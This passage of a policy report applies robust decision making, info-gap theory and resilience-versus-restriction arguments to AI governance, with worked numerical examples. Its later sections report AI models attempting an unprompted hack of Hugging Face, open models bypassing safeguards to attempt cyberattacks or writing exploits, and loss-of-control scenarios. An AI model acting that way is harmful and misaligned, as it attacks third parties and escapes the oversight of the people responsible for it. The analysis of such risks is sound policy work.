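Many supporters of RDM recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that achieves an acceptable result across the widest range of possibilities. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for an option that is good enough. Info-gap theory also recommends robust satisficing, but it measures robustness by how wrong a best estimate can be before the policy's result becomes unacceptable.

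Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether robust satisficing is rational. They point out that RDM is too new to have a track record on decisions whose effects unfold over many decades, so the case for the rule has to rest on theory. The main argument is that a policy that is best under one estimate may be disastrous under others that fit the evidence just as well.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare a set of reasonable probabilities to a committee whose members each hold one of them. A government that maximises expected value under its best guess listens to a single member. If it applies maximin to the expected values, it listens only to whichever member scores each policy lowest. Robust satisficing gives every member a vote, including those with moderate views.

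The comparison with voting also helps explain why a government might look for acceptable policies instead of counting how often each policy is best. Of the 24 futures, Gate has the highest expected value in 13, Permit in 6 and Halt in 5. Suppose officials divided Gate into three versions that differed only in minor details, and each was best in four or five of Gate's 13 futures. Permit would then come first with 6, although nobody had found a new reason to prefer it. Vote splitting can let an unpopular candidate win an election in the same way, when similar rivals divide the majority. If officials instead counted the futures in which each policy reaches 100, as in approval voting, each version of Gate would still have about 14.

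However, RDM analysts often count a policy as acceptable in a future if its regret there is low. In 2003 Lempert and two co-authors defended this measure, arguing that decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it brings back menu dependence. Suppose the government accepts a policy in a given future if its expected value there is within 100 of the best policy's. Gate is acceptable in 21 futures, Permit in 12 and Halt in 9. If Accelerate, the subsidised rapid release, joins the list, Permit's count drops to 2 and Halt's only to 8, so Halt overtakes Permit. If the government instead required an expected value of at least 100, adding Accelerate would not change the other policies' counts.

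Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed requirement, and they give a further reason that applies to dangers such as climate change and AI. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. But the chosen policy would have zero regret, because no available policy would have done better. This is a good reason to use a fixed requirement for catastrophic risks, although the government still has to defend the number it picks.

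Robust satisficing also does not account for how far a policy exceeds or misses the requirement. If the requirement is 100, Halt fails in all 24 futures but never falls below −50, whereas Gate passes in 14 but falls to −374 in the worst. Someone who cared about the size of the losses could reasonably prefer Halt. The rule might even permit a dominated policy, such as a climate plan that is good enough in most futures but worse than another plan in all of them. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition, so that a government can use other grounds to choose among the policies that meet it.

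They consider another objection stronger. Approving acceptable options may be better than voting for a single favourite, but other voting methods do not need a threshold. A supporter of robust satisficing has to show that it is also better than those methods.

### Whether counting futures assigns probabilities

RDM's supporters often say that nobody can give reliable probabilities under deep uncertainty. Critics reply that anyone who counts futures is implicitly assigning probabilities. Saying that Gate is more robust than Permit because Gate passes in 14 futures and Permit in 8 makes sense only if each future deserves roughly equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad trace RDM's idea of robustness partly to a rule by the management scholar Martin Starr that explicitly gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities.

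Weights of this kind can commit a government to a single probability after all. If it regards the six values of *p* as equally likely to be correct, its own probability of the Catastrophic state should be their average, 25%. That exceeds the highest published estimate compared earlier, which was 20%.

The choice of futures can also change the result. If the government removes every future in which *p* is above 0.2, 12 remain. With a requirement of −60, all three policies pass in all 12, so Halt's lead came entirely from futures more dangerous than those estimates suggest. With a requirement of 100, Gate passes in 11 and Permit in 8. Gate's advantage over Permit is therefore less sensitive to the choice of futures than Halt's advantage over Gate.

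Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence. When evidence is incomplete, it may be rational to hold an imprecise opinion, represented by a set of probabilities. If no member of the set is the correct one, then measuring how many members support a policy is different from measuring how likely those members are to be correct. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM's supporters often describe probabilities as unknown, which implies that a correct one exists. The defence is weaker still when analysts count possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

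A better reply is that analysts can use RDM to inform a discussion without using it to make the choice. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, Lempert and three co-authors wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy". They saw its purpose as reducing a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. Helgeson likewise thinks research on deep uncertainty mainly contributes to how people frame decisions, whereas decision theorists concentrate on how to choose once a decision is framed.

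This reply works for scenario discovery. The number of other futures the analysts ran does not affect whether Gate reaches 100 when *p* is 0.4 and the loss is 600. Ministers can learn where Gate fails and then debate whether those conditions are realistic, without giving the futures equal weight. But the reply does not cover every use of RDM. The Californian water agency compared its plans by the number of futures in which they failed, and a count presented to officials is likely to influence them even if the analysts call it a discussion aid. Analysts can limit this problem by reporting how the counts change when they choose the futures differently.

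### How far RDM has reached AI policy

No complete RDM analysis of a major AI policy appears to have been published. RAND uses the method in areas such as water planning, energy and coastal protection, according to its *Expert Insights*. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a general case for methods of this kind during periods of social transformation, arguing that relying on predictions at such times can undermine trust in experts, and that analysts should work with several models and involve the public in looking for robust policies. The argument fits AI well, but it is not a test of any AI policy.

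Some writers have proposed applying RDM directly to AI. Mengesha, for example, would use it to improve AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have internal triggers that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of capability. Mengesha objects that these triggers apply within one company and to one type of hazard at a time, that they are not based on external signs of harm to society, and that other organisations cannot learn from them how a company would respond. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios, so that a regulator could find the gaps before a crisis.

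*Rebooting AI Governance* proposes building agent-based models, in which simulated companies, regulators and users each follow their own rules and affect one another. Analysts would then search for policies that do well across tens of thousands of scenarios. The paper outlines models for fairness and existential risk, but describes them as "very rough and preliminary". *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) also recommends simulation because it can expose unintended consequences before a government adopts a rule, and calls it one of the most underused tools in AI governance.

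The closest published work to an actual application is a simulation in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). It examines three harms that generative AI might cause through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation can be combined in more than two billion ways.

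For each combination it tested, the system had a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model aligned with ratings from members of the public then rated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. Barnett and colleagues combined this score with the measures' public support and cost, estimating the cost themselves. A search algorithm looked for the combinations with the highest totals. It selected only a few cheap and popular measures when the three factors had equal weight, and many more measures when reducing harm had priority.

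This study covers a vast number of policies but only three stories for each harm, whereas an RDM analysis typically tests a few policies in many futures. It also measures how much people would expect a policy to help, not how much it would help. The results could suggest policies for an RDM analysis to test, but they cannot show which would still work if the assumptions about AI were wrong.

Other work uses parts of the approach without simulating futures by computer. Sarma and colleagues look for investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Girven describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants played through nine AI scenarios across 52 sessions.

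The main obstacle to a full analysis is the lack of suitable models. The Californian analysts could build on established knowledge of how rain reaches aquifers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI capabilities, company behaviour, misuse and regulation affect one another. Analysts using RDM can include several rival models and do not need a single correct one, but they cannot discover a type of failure that none of those models contains. The first useful applications to AI may therefore be narrow, such as planning how many AI models a regulator must be able to test each year. Analysts understand the relationships involved in that problem better than they understand the causes of a global catastrophe.

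## Info-gap theory: how wrong an estimate can be before a policy fails

Info-gap theory is a method for choosing between policies when the decision maker has a best estimate but does not know how far to trust it. Info-gap analysts start from the estimate and allow for larger and larger errors in it until each policy fails, whereas RDM analysts test policies across many futures. Ben-Haim originally developed the method for engineering. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) defines an info-gap as the disparity between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision.

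One of Ben-Haim's examples shows how badly a reasonable estimate can fail. In American data for 1961 to 1967, inflation was 0.87 points lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment. In the data for 1980 to 1983, it was 3.34 points lower. An adviser who had planned around the earlier number would have been wrong by a factor of nearly four.

Researchers have applied info-gap theory to monetary policy, endangered species and the inspection of shipping containers. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* uses it to rank ways of controlling tuberculosis by how large the fractional error in the model could be before each would miss a target. As with RDM, no worked study of frontier AI regulation appears to have been published.

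### Estimate, horizon and requirement

An info-gap analysis needs a model that predicts the outcome of each policy. For Permit, Gate and Halt, the expected-value formulas can do this job. With the Harmful state at 20% and *p* as the probability of the Catastrophic state, they are 330 − 1400*p* for Permit, 286 − 620*p* for Gate and −100*p* for Halt. The government then supplies three things:

- A best estimate. Suppose it is *p* = 0.02, the same figure as the median expert's forecast for slow AI progress in the 2026 survey.
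- A family of ranges around the estimate, which widen with a number *h* that Ben-Haim calls the horizon of uncertainty. When *h* is 0.01, the range runs from 1% to 3%. When *h* is 0.1, it runs from 0% to 12%, because a probability cannot be negative. The ranges are nested, meaning that each one contains all the narrower ones.
- A minimum acceptable result, *r*.

The government does not have to say how large the error really is, or how likely any value in a range is. A policy's robustness is the largest *h* at which it still achieves *r* for every value of *p* in the range. In symbols, the robustness of policy *c* is

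*ĥ*(*c*, *r*) = max {*h* : *EV*(*c*) ≥ *r* for every *p* within *h* of 0.02}.

All three policies do worse as *p* rises, so the analyst only has to check the top of the range, where *p* is 0.02 + *h*. For Permit, this means solving 330 − 1400(0.02 + *h*) = *r*. The same step for each policy gives:

- Permit: *ĥ* = (330 − *r*)/1400 − 0.02
- Gate: *ĥ* = (286 − *r*)/620 − 0.02
- Halt: *ĥ* = −*r*/100 − 0.02

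If the government requires an expected value of at least 100, Permit's robustness is about 0.14 and Gate's is 0.28. Permit therefore remains acceptable until *p* reaches about 16%, and Gate until 30%. Halt's expected value never reaches 100, so it has no robustness.

### Why a demanding government might choose Permit

As in the 24 futures, the policies' ranking changes with the requirement. The table gives each policy's robustness in percentage points, and a dash means the policy misses the requirement even if the 2% estimate is right.

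| Required expected value | Permit | Gate | Halt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 260 | 3.0 | 2.2 | – |
| 200 | 7.3 | 11.9 | – |
| 100 | 14.4 | 28.0 | – |
| 0 | 21.6 | 44.1 | – |
| −60 | 25.9 | 53.8 | 58.0 |

The robustness curves for Permit and Gate, plotted against *r*, cross near *r* = 251. Permit is the more robust of the two only if the government requires more than that. At the crossing, both policies can tolerate a *p* of up to 5.6%, which is also the probability at which their expected values are equal. Halt is more robust than Gate only when *r* is below −55.

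Ben-Haim proves for a class of linear models that two such curves cross if and only if the option that looks better under the estimate is also more sensitive to error. Permit and Gate meet this condition. At *p* = 0.02, Permit's expected value is 302 and Gate's is 273.6, but each percentage point added to *p* lowers Permit's value by 14 and Gate's by only 6.2.

The more demanding government, which needs 260, should choose Permit even though it is the more fragile policy, because Gate yields only 273.6 when the estimate is right and so has little to spare. A minister who promises the full 302 that Permit should deliver leaves no room for any upward error in *p*.

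Ben-Haim pairs robustness with opportuneness, which measures how easily a policy could do better than expected. It is the smallest *h* at which at least one value in the range would produce a payoff chosen as a windfall, so a lower number is better. If the government sets the windfall at 320, Permit reaches it when *p* is about 0.7%, so the estimate has to be too high by only 1.3 percentage points. Gate yields at most 286, even if a catastrophe is impossible. Permit is therefore more opportune, although Gate is more robust at most of the requirements in the table.

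Ben-Haim writes in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that analysts concerned with health or technological safety usually concentrate on robustness but can use opportuneness to break a tie. A government that required exactly 251 could choose Permit on that basis. The example probably understates the possible windfalls from AI, because *p* can be at most two points lower than the estimate. A fuller analysis would also treat the benefits in the Benign state as uncertain.

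### The innovation dilemma

People often have to choose between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is less well understood. Ben-Haim calls this an innovation dilemma, and gives new immunisation programmes and genetically engineered seeds as examples. He argues that the right choice depends on what the decision maker needs. There is no reason to risk the new option if the familiar one reliably meets the need, but if the familiar one is bound to fall short, the new one is at least as likely to succeed.

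Suppose a hospital's current procedure identifies about 90% of urgent cases, give or take 2 points. An AI system seems likely to identify 95%, but staff have tested it so little that this estimate could be off by 12 points. If the hospital must identify at least 85%, it should keep the current procedure, because the AI system might identify only 83%. If it must identify at least 93%, only the AI system might succeed, because the current procedure identifies at most 92%.

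For a government deciding whether to allow AI at all, Halt is the familiar option. Its expected value lies between −80 and 0 whatever the probability of a catastrophe. A government that could accept −80 would be certain to get at least that by choosing Halt. If it needed any positive result, perhaps because it had too few doctors for an ageing population, Halt would be certain to fail. The argument for adopting AI therefore depends partly on how well a country can manage without it, which estimates of AI risk don't measure.

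This reasoning assumes that people understand the consequences of keeping current practice. That is plausible for the hospital, which has records of its current procedure. It is less plausible for a country that bans advanced AI while its trading partners and rivals adopt it, since nobody has experience of that situation either. The case for treating a ban as the safe choice weakens as life without domestic AI becomes less familiar.

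Even with a clear requirement, the analysis may not give a decisive answer. In *Info-Gap Theory*, a summary of a talk that covered public policy, Ben-Haim (2025) describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous".

### Sniedovich's objections

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. One of his objections is that the theory is not new. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) proves that its robustness model is an instance of maximin, although Ben-Haim's books presented the theory as radically different from other theories of decision under uncertainty.

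The proof treats the decision as a game against nature. The government chooses a policy and a horizon *h*, and nature then chooses the most damaging value of *p* within *h* of the estimate. The government scores *h* if the policy still achieves *r*, and zero otherwise. If *r* is 100 and the government chooses Gate with a horizon of 0.28, it scores 0.28, because Gate still yields 100 when *p* is 30%. With a horizon of 0.30, nature sets *p* at 32%, Gate yields only about 88, and the government scores zero. A policy's robustness is the best score it can guarantee, so choosing the most robust policy is the same as playing maximin in this game. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, gives a shorter version of the proof and calls the robustness model "a Maximin model in disguise".

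Sniedovich's more serious objection concerns the estimate. The theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Yet analysts search outwards from the estimate and stop at the first failure, so they learn nothing about the possibilities beyond it. Sniedovich proves that a policy's robustness stays the same however far the range of possibilities extends past that point. For example, Gate's robustness at a requirement of 100 is 0.28 whether the highest possible value of *p* is 35% or 80%.

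In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a final value of 10 for each unit invested. If the estimated values of the assets are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first. If the estimates are 20 and 20, it is an equal split, and the robustness is about twice as high. An investor who has no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates cannot justify choosing one split over the other. Sniedovich says that if the investor does have a reliable estimate, the uncertainty was not severe.

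Sniedovich's online *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* is harsher, comparing the method to turning a rumour into a robust decision and calling it "voodoo decision theory". Some practitioners have expressed the concern more mildly. A 2009 report for Britain's Environment Agency, quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), says that info-gap analysts assume they already know the most likely future, and finds this paradoxical under severe uncertainty. This slightly overstates the problem, because info-gap theory assigns no probabilities to its ranges and does not require the estimate to be the most likely value. But an analyst who ranks policies by how wrong an estimate can be before they fail still needs some reason for choosing that estimate.

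### How robust satisficing differs from worst-case analysis

Ben-Haim replies that info-gap theory and worst-case analysis answer different questions. Worst-case analysis estimates how bad the outcome could be, so analysts must first set a limit on how wrong their model could be. Info-gap theory doesn't need that limit, because it measures how wrong the model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) draws a similar distinction in machine learning, where worst-case methods need a set of possibilities of a chosen size and robust satisficing needs only a target.

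Ben-Haim adds that people usually understand extreme events least, so a policy built around a supposed worst case relies on their weakest knowledge. Maximin and info-gap theory can also recommend different policies. If *p* could be anything up to 80%, the lowest expected values are −790 for Permit, −210 for Gate and −80 for Halt. A government using maximin would choose Halt, while one that used info-gap theory and required an expected value of at least 100 would choose Gate.

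Sniedovich's proof that info-gap theory is a form of maximin is sound, and it refutes the claim that the theory is radically new. But in the proof, a policy's score is the size of the error it can withstand, whereas maximin normally compares how well people fare. Info-gap theory can therefore be a form of maximin without giving up large benefits for a slightly better worst case, as ordinary maximin does.

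The difference in inputs is smaller than Ben-Haim suggests. A government that uses maximin with an upper limit on *p* will choose Permit if the limit is below 5.6%, Gate if it is between 5.6% and 55%, and Halt if it is above 55%. An info-gap analyst gets the same three answers by setting *r* above 251, between −55 and 251, or below −55, so every choice of requirement has a matching choice of worst case. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for another form of robust satisficing, under certain mathematical conditions. The practical advantage of info-gap theory is that ministers may find it easier to defend a minimum acceptable result than a maximum probability of catastrophe.

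They still have to defend it, and a sharp cut-off is hard to justify. In *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, McCarthy discusses a manager who must decide how long to search for an invasive plant. If the manager only wants to keep the total cost within six hours of work, and removing the plant would take three, the best plan is to search for three hours, whatever the chance that the plant is there. McCarthy points out that this replaces an uncertain probability with an uncertain threshold. Few managers would be content with a cost just under six hours but unhappy with one just over it. A government would have similar trouble defending a choice of Gate based on a requirement of 250 if it would have chosen Permit at 252.

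### When a poor estimate matters

The objection about the estimate is weak when *p* is the only uncertain number. If the best estimate were 10% instead of 2%, the robustness of both Permit and Gate would fall by 8 percentage points, and Gate would still be ahead at a requirement of 100. Gate achieves 100 wherever Permit does, and also when *p* is between about 16% and 30%. So whatever probabilities someone assigns to the values of *p*, Gate is at least as likely as Permit to meet the requirement. Ben-Haim proves a general version of this result for cases where one number is uncertain and the outcome only rises or only falls as that number increases.

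Real policies depend on more than one uncertain number. Suppose the government also doubts that Gate would limit the loss in the Catastrophic state to 300. It must then decide how much error in the loss to assume for each percentage point of error in *p*, and info-gap theory does not determine the correct scale. If the government allows the loss to be 10 higher for each point, Gate can tolerate an error of about 20.5 points in *p* at a requirement of 100, compared with 14.4 for Permit. If it allows the loss to be 50 higher for each point, Gate can tolerate only 12.8 points, and Permit becomes the more robust policy.

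The estimate now matters too. If the government keeps the first scale but starts from an estimated loss of 800, Gate's robustness falls to 12.9 points and Permit again comes out ahead. This illustrates Sniedovich's objection, and Ben-Haim's reply does not resolve it. Ben-Haim also has a theorem that links robustness to the chance of success when several numbers are uncertain, but it requires the analyst to have captured how those numbers vary. He cites evidence that foraging animals and financial investors use robust strategies in settings where competition eliminates poor bets, but governments setting rules for a possible catastrophe cannot make the same bet many times.

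Ben-Haim answers Sniedovich's *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) by saying that a small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while a large one justifies it over a wide area. The analyst must judge whether a robustness is large. This is reasonable, but it brings back the question of how wrong the estimate might be. If everyone agreed that *p* was below 10%, Permit's 14 points would be ample, because both policies would be sure to reach 100 and Gate's extra robustness would add no protection. That extra robustness has value only if *p* might be between about 16% and 30%. The concerned experts' estimate of 20% falls in that range, so a government that takes them seriously has a reason to accept Gate's drawbacks in return for the extra margin.

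Hayes, Barry, Hosack and Peters conclude in a 2013 review, quoted in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), that users of info-gap theory should explain why it suits their particular problem instead of simply asserting that it handles severe uncertainty. In AI policy, it suits a dispute over one number better than a dispute over many.

Analysts can also use the central idea without a formula. Ben-Haim (2018), in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, discusses the surprise attack on American forces in Vietnam during the 1968 Tet holiday. American analysts had seen unusual military preparations but were convinced that the enemy would not fight during a sacred holiday. If they had dropped that assumption, the same evidence would have pointed to a possible offensive. An AI regulator could similarly ask which assumption,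 if false, would overturn its judgement that a system is safe to release.

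## Resilience or restriction: which AI policies are robust

People who agree that AI policy should work even if its assumptions are wrong still disagree about which policies meet that standard. Some want to make society better able to absorb harm from AI, while others want to limit who can obtain the most dangerous systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a well-known case for resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to guide policy. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them prove false. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. Nonproliferation measures include export controls, licences to build or distribute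 advanced models, and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity to respond, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
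- Preparing direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
- Spreading AI and the power to regulate it, through competition, open release of models, wide access for defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. They concede that spreading AI widely might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still pursue this cautiously for now, while preparing to change course if AI takes a different path.

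"No regret" has a looser meaning here than in the minimax-regret rule. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a measure beats doing nothing, not whether it beats every alternative. An early warning system that never detects anything still costs money, so a government that built one would have some regret in the minimax sense, though perhaps not much.

At least one of the "no regret" measures could do harm. Encouraging hospitals and power companies to defend themselves with AI gives AI systems access to critical networks, which is dangerous if those systems turn out to be unreliable or to pursue goals of their own.

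### The case against restricting access

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published another essay with the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the writer Derek Thompson's suggestion that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint. Nonproliferation could fail if a technical breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, and a government that had relied on it would have few other defences. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one failure does less damage.

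Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and its core techniques are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demands for such restrictions to grow as AI improves, and ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

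Restriction might also create new dangers. If many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. If only a few companies can build advanced models, only their researchers will have the deep access that some safety research needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument therefore counts more heavily against Halt than against a light version of Gate. They also admit that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government has a poor record of providing them. A resilience policy that is robust in theory could therefore fail because it isn't carried out.

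### The case for restricting access

Resilience works only if society survives the first shock and has time to adapt, so a society that recovers well from many small attacks may still be unable to recover from a very large one. Software companies learned from early computer worms because the attacks did billions of dollars of damage but left the companies able to repair their products. An engineered pandemic might not give society the same chance to adapt. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that the most concrete catastrophic risk is in biosecurity, because AI would only have to lower the skill needed to design and make a pathogen.

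Some decisions are also irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that developers who release a model's weights, or parameters, can no longer monitor its use, ban abusive users, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. This irreversibility favours waiting when officials expect to learn something useful, although waiting also delays the benefits of release.

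Even a short delay could be valuable. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor think a few months is too little to rely on. Whether they are right depends on how much defenders can do in that time, which varies by danger.

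*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the case for resilience can survive its criticisms. The two sides disagree mainly about whether resilience is enough by itself.

### How far open-weight models lag

Several organisations have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates for general ability and cyber skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines one leading Chinese model.

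| Source | Ability | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures broadly support the claim that the lag is months long. UK AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the time to prepare may be shrinking. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

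The lag differs from the time a restriction would gain. The estimates start when a company releases a closed model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same level earlier with private models. Developers could give defenders more time to prepare by granting them access before release. But criminals may not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can get around a closed model's safeguards.

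A government that restricts open-weight releases on its own may gain very little. In December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. If the United States had banned open releases by its own companies, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model.

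### Cyberattack

Open-weight models can already carry out some cyberattacks. The UK AISI and the US CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that they found it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself when directed to do so and given initial access. According to TechInformed, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the model's weights.

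Closed models were still more dangerous than open ones. The leading American models developed full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 developed none. The open models' lag therefore gave defenders time to prepare for a serious threat.

Defenders have to use that time well. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting future models would not remove this threat, because GLM-5.3 is already available. Software makers could reduce it by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which would also help against human attackers.

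Narayanan and Kapoor see an encouraging precedent in automated tools that search for software flaws. For years these tools have worked faster than any human, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But some defenders are much slower than others. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

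The case for resilience is strongest for cyberattacks, because society can repair the damage from most of them. A delay of a few months would make resilience more valuable if governments used the time to help hospitals, schools and power companies, but would achieve little otherwise.

Developers can also combine restriction with openness. Narayanan and Kapoor classify the removal of dangerous capabilities as nonproliferation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights.

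### Biological misuse

An AI model can supply information about biological weapons, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening the defences at those later stages. Governments could screen orders for synthetic biological material, track dangerous substances and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

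Many of these resilience measures are restrictions too. They move the chokepoint from the AI model to the laboratory supplier, which may be a better place because supplies, like uranium, are physical. But a single careless supplier could undermine a screening system, so this kind of resilience does not entirely avoid the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor see in nonproliferation.

Open release removes one layer of protection, because anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an openly released model, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. The test did not check whether the answers were accurate, so it does not show how much they would help an attacker.

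The argument for restriction is stronger for biological attack than for cyberattack because the harm could be permanent. However, a delay of a few months is short compared with the years governments often take to pass major laws. If a government has not begun to set up screening, the delay may end before the defences exist. Anyone who supports restriction to gain time against biological attack therefore has a reason to fund resilience as well.

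### Loss of control

Open release conflicts most directly with safety if people might lose control of AI systems. If thousands of people ran copies of a dangerous system on private computers, nobody could switch them all off. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss, and they reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. Their support for open models depends heavily on these views.

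Restricting access to AI models does not protect against failures inside the companies that still have access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models tried to hack into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. A ban on open release would not have prevented the attempt and might have weakened the defence.

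The incident supports resilience against current systems. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligent system, which might overcome defences that worked in 2026. Restriction might also fail in that case, since a few companies would hold the most dangerous systems and a serious failure at any of them might be enough.

### Capability-based planning

Defence and emergency planners often ask which capabilities they would need in many different crises, instead of preparing for the most likely one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that governments do the same for AI. Its cautionary example is Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19.

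The proposal favours capabilities that are useful in many futures and cheap protection against the worst ones. It follows the principles of robust decision making, but uses written scenarios and human ratings instead of a computer model. The scenarios cover cyberattack, biological attack, loss of control and the concentration of power. Within each of these classes, the planners vary the combination of features, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, to make the scenarios as different as possible.

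A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing AI models that are already in use. Raters judge whether each capability would be relevant in a scenario, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether it has a substitute, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others. Officials can then rank the capabilities under any of five rules:

- The no-regret rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring.
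- The strict-effectiveness rule counts only capabilities that change the outcome of the crisis.
- The misuse-averse rule excludes capabilities that endanger third parties.
- The minimax rule favours capabilities that have no substitute.
- The insurance rule looks only at the worst cases.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, and rated each one no more than twice. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If larger studies confirm this, governments could start building those capabilities before agreeing on how cautious to be. They could, for example, decide in advance which agency would lead in each kind of crisis.

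Under the strict-effectiveness rule, by contrast, mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems was decisive in 32%. The capabilities that only the very worst scenarios required were also forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure. These results suggest a middle course between resilience and restriction, in which a government develops the ability to restrict AI quickly but uses it only when necessary.

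Mengesha and colleagues treat the rankings as tentative and acknowledge that the choice of scenarios limits what planners can find. The mix of scenarios can change the ranking, as it can with counts of futures in RDM. American emergency planners had this problem when 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism.

### Which claims depend on leaving out a state

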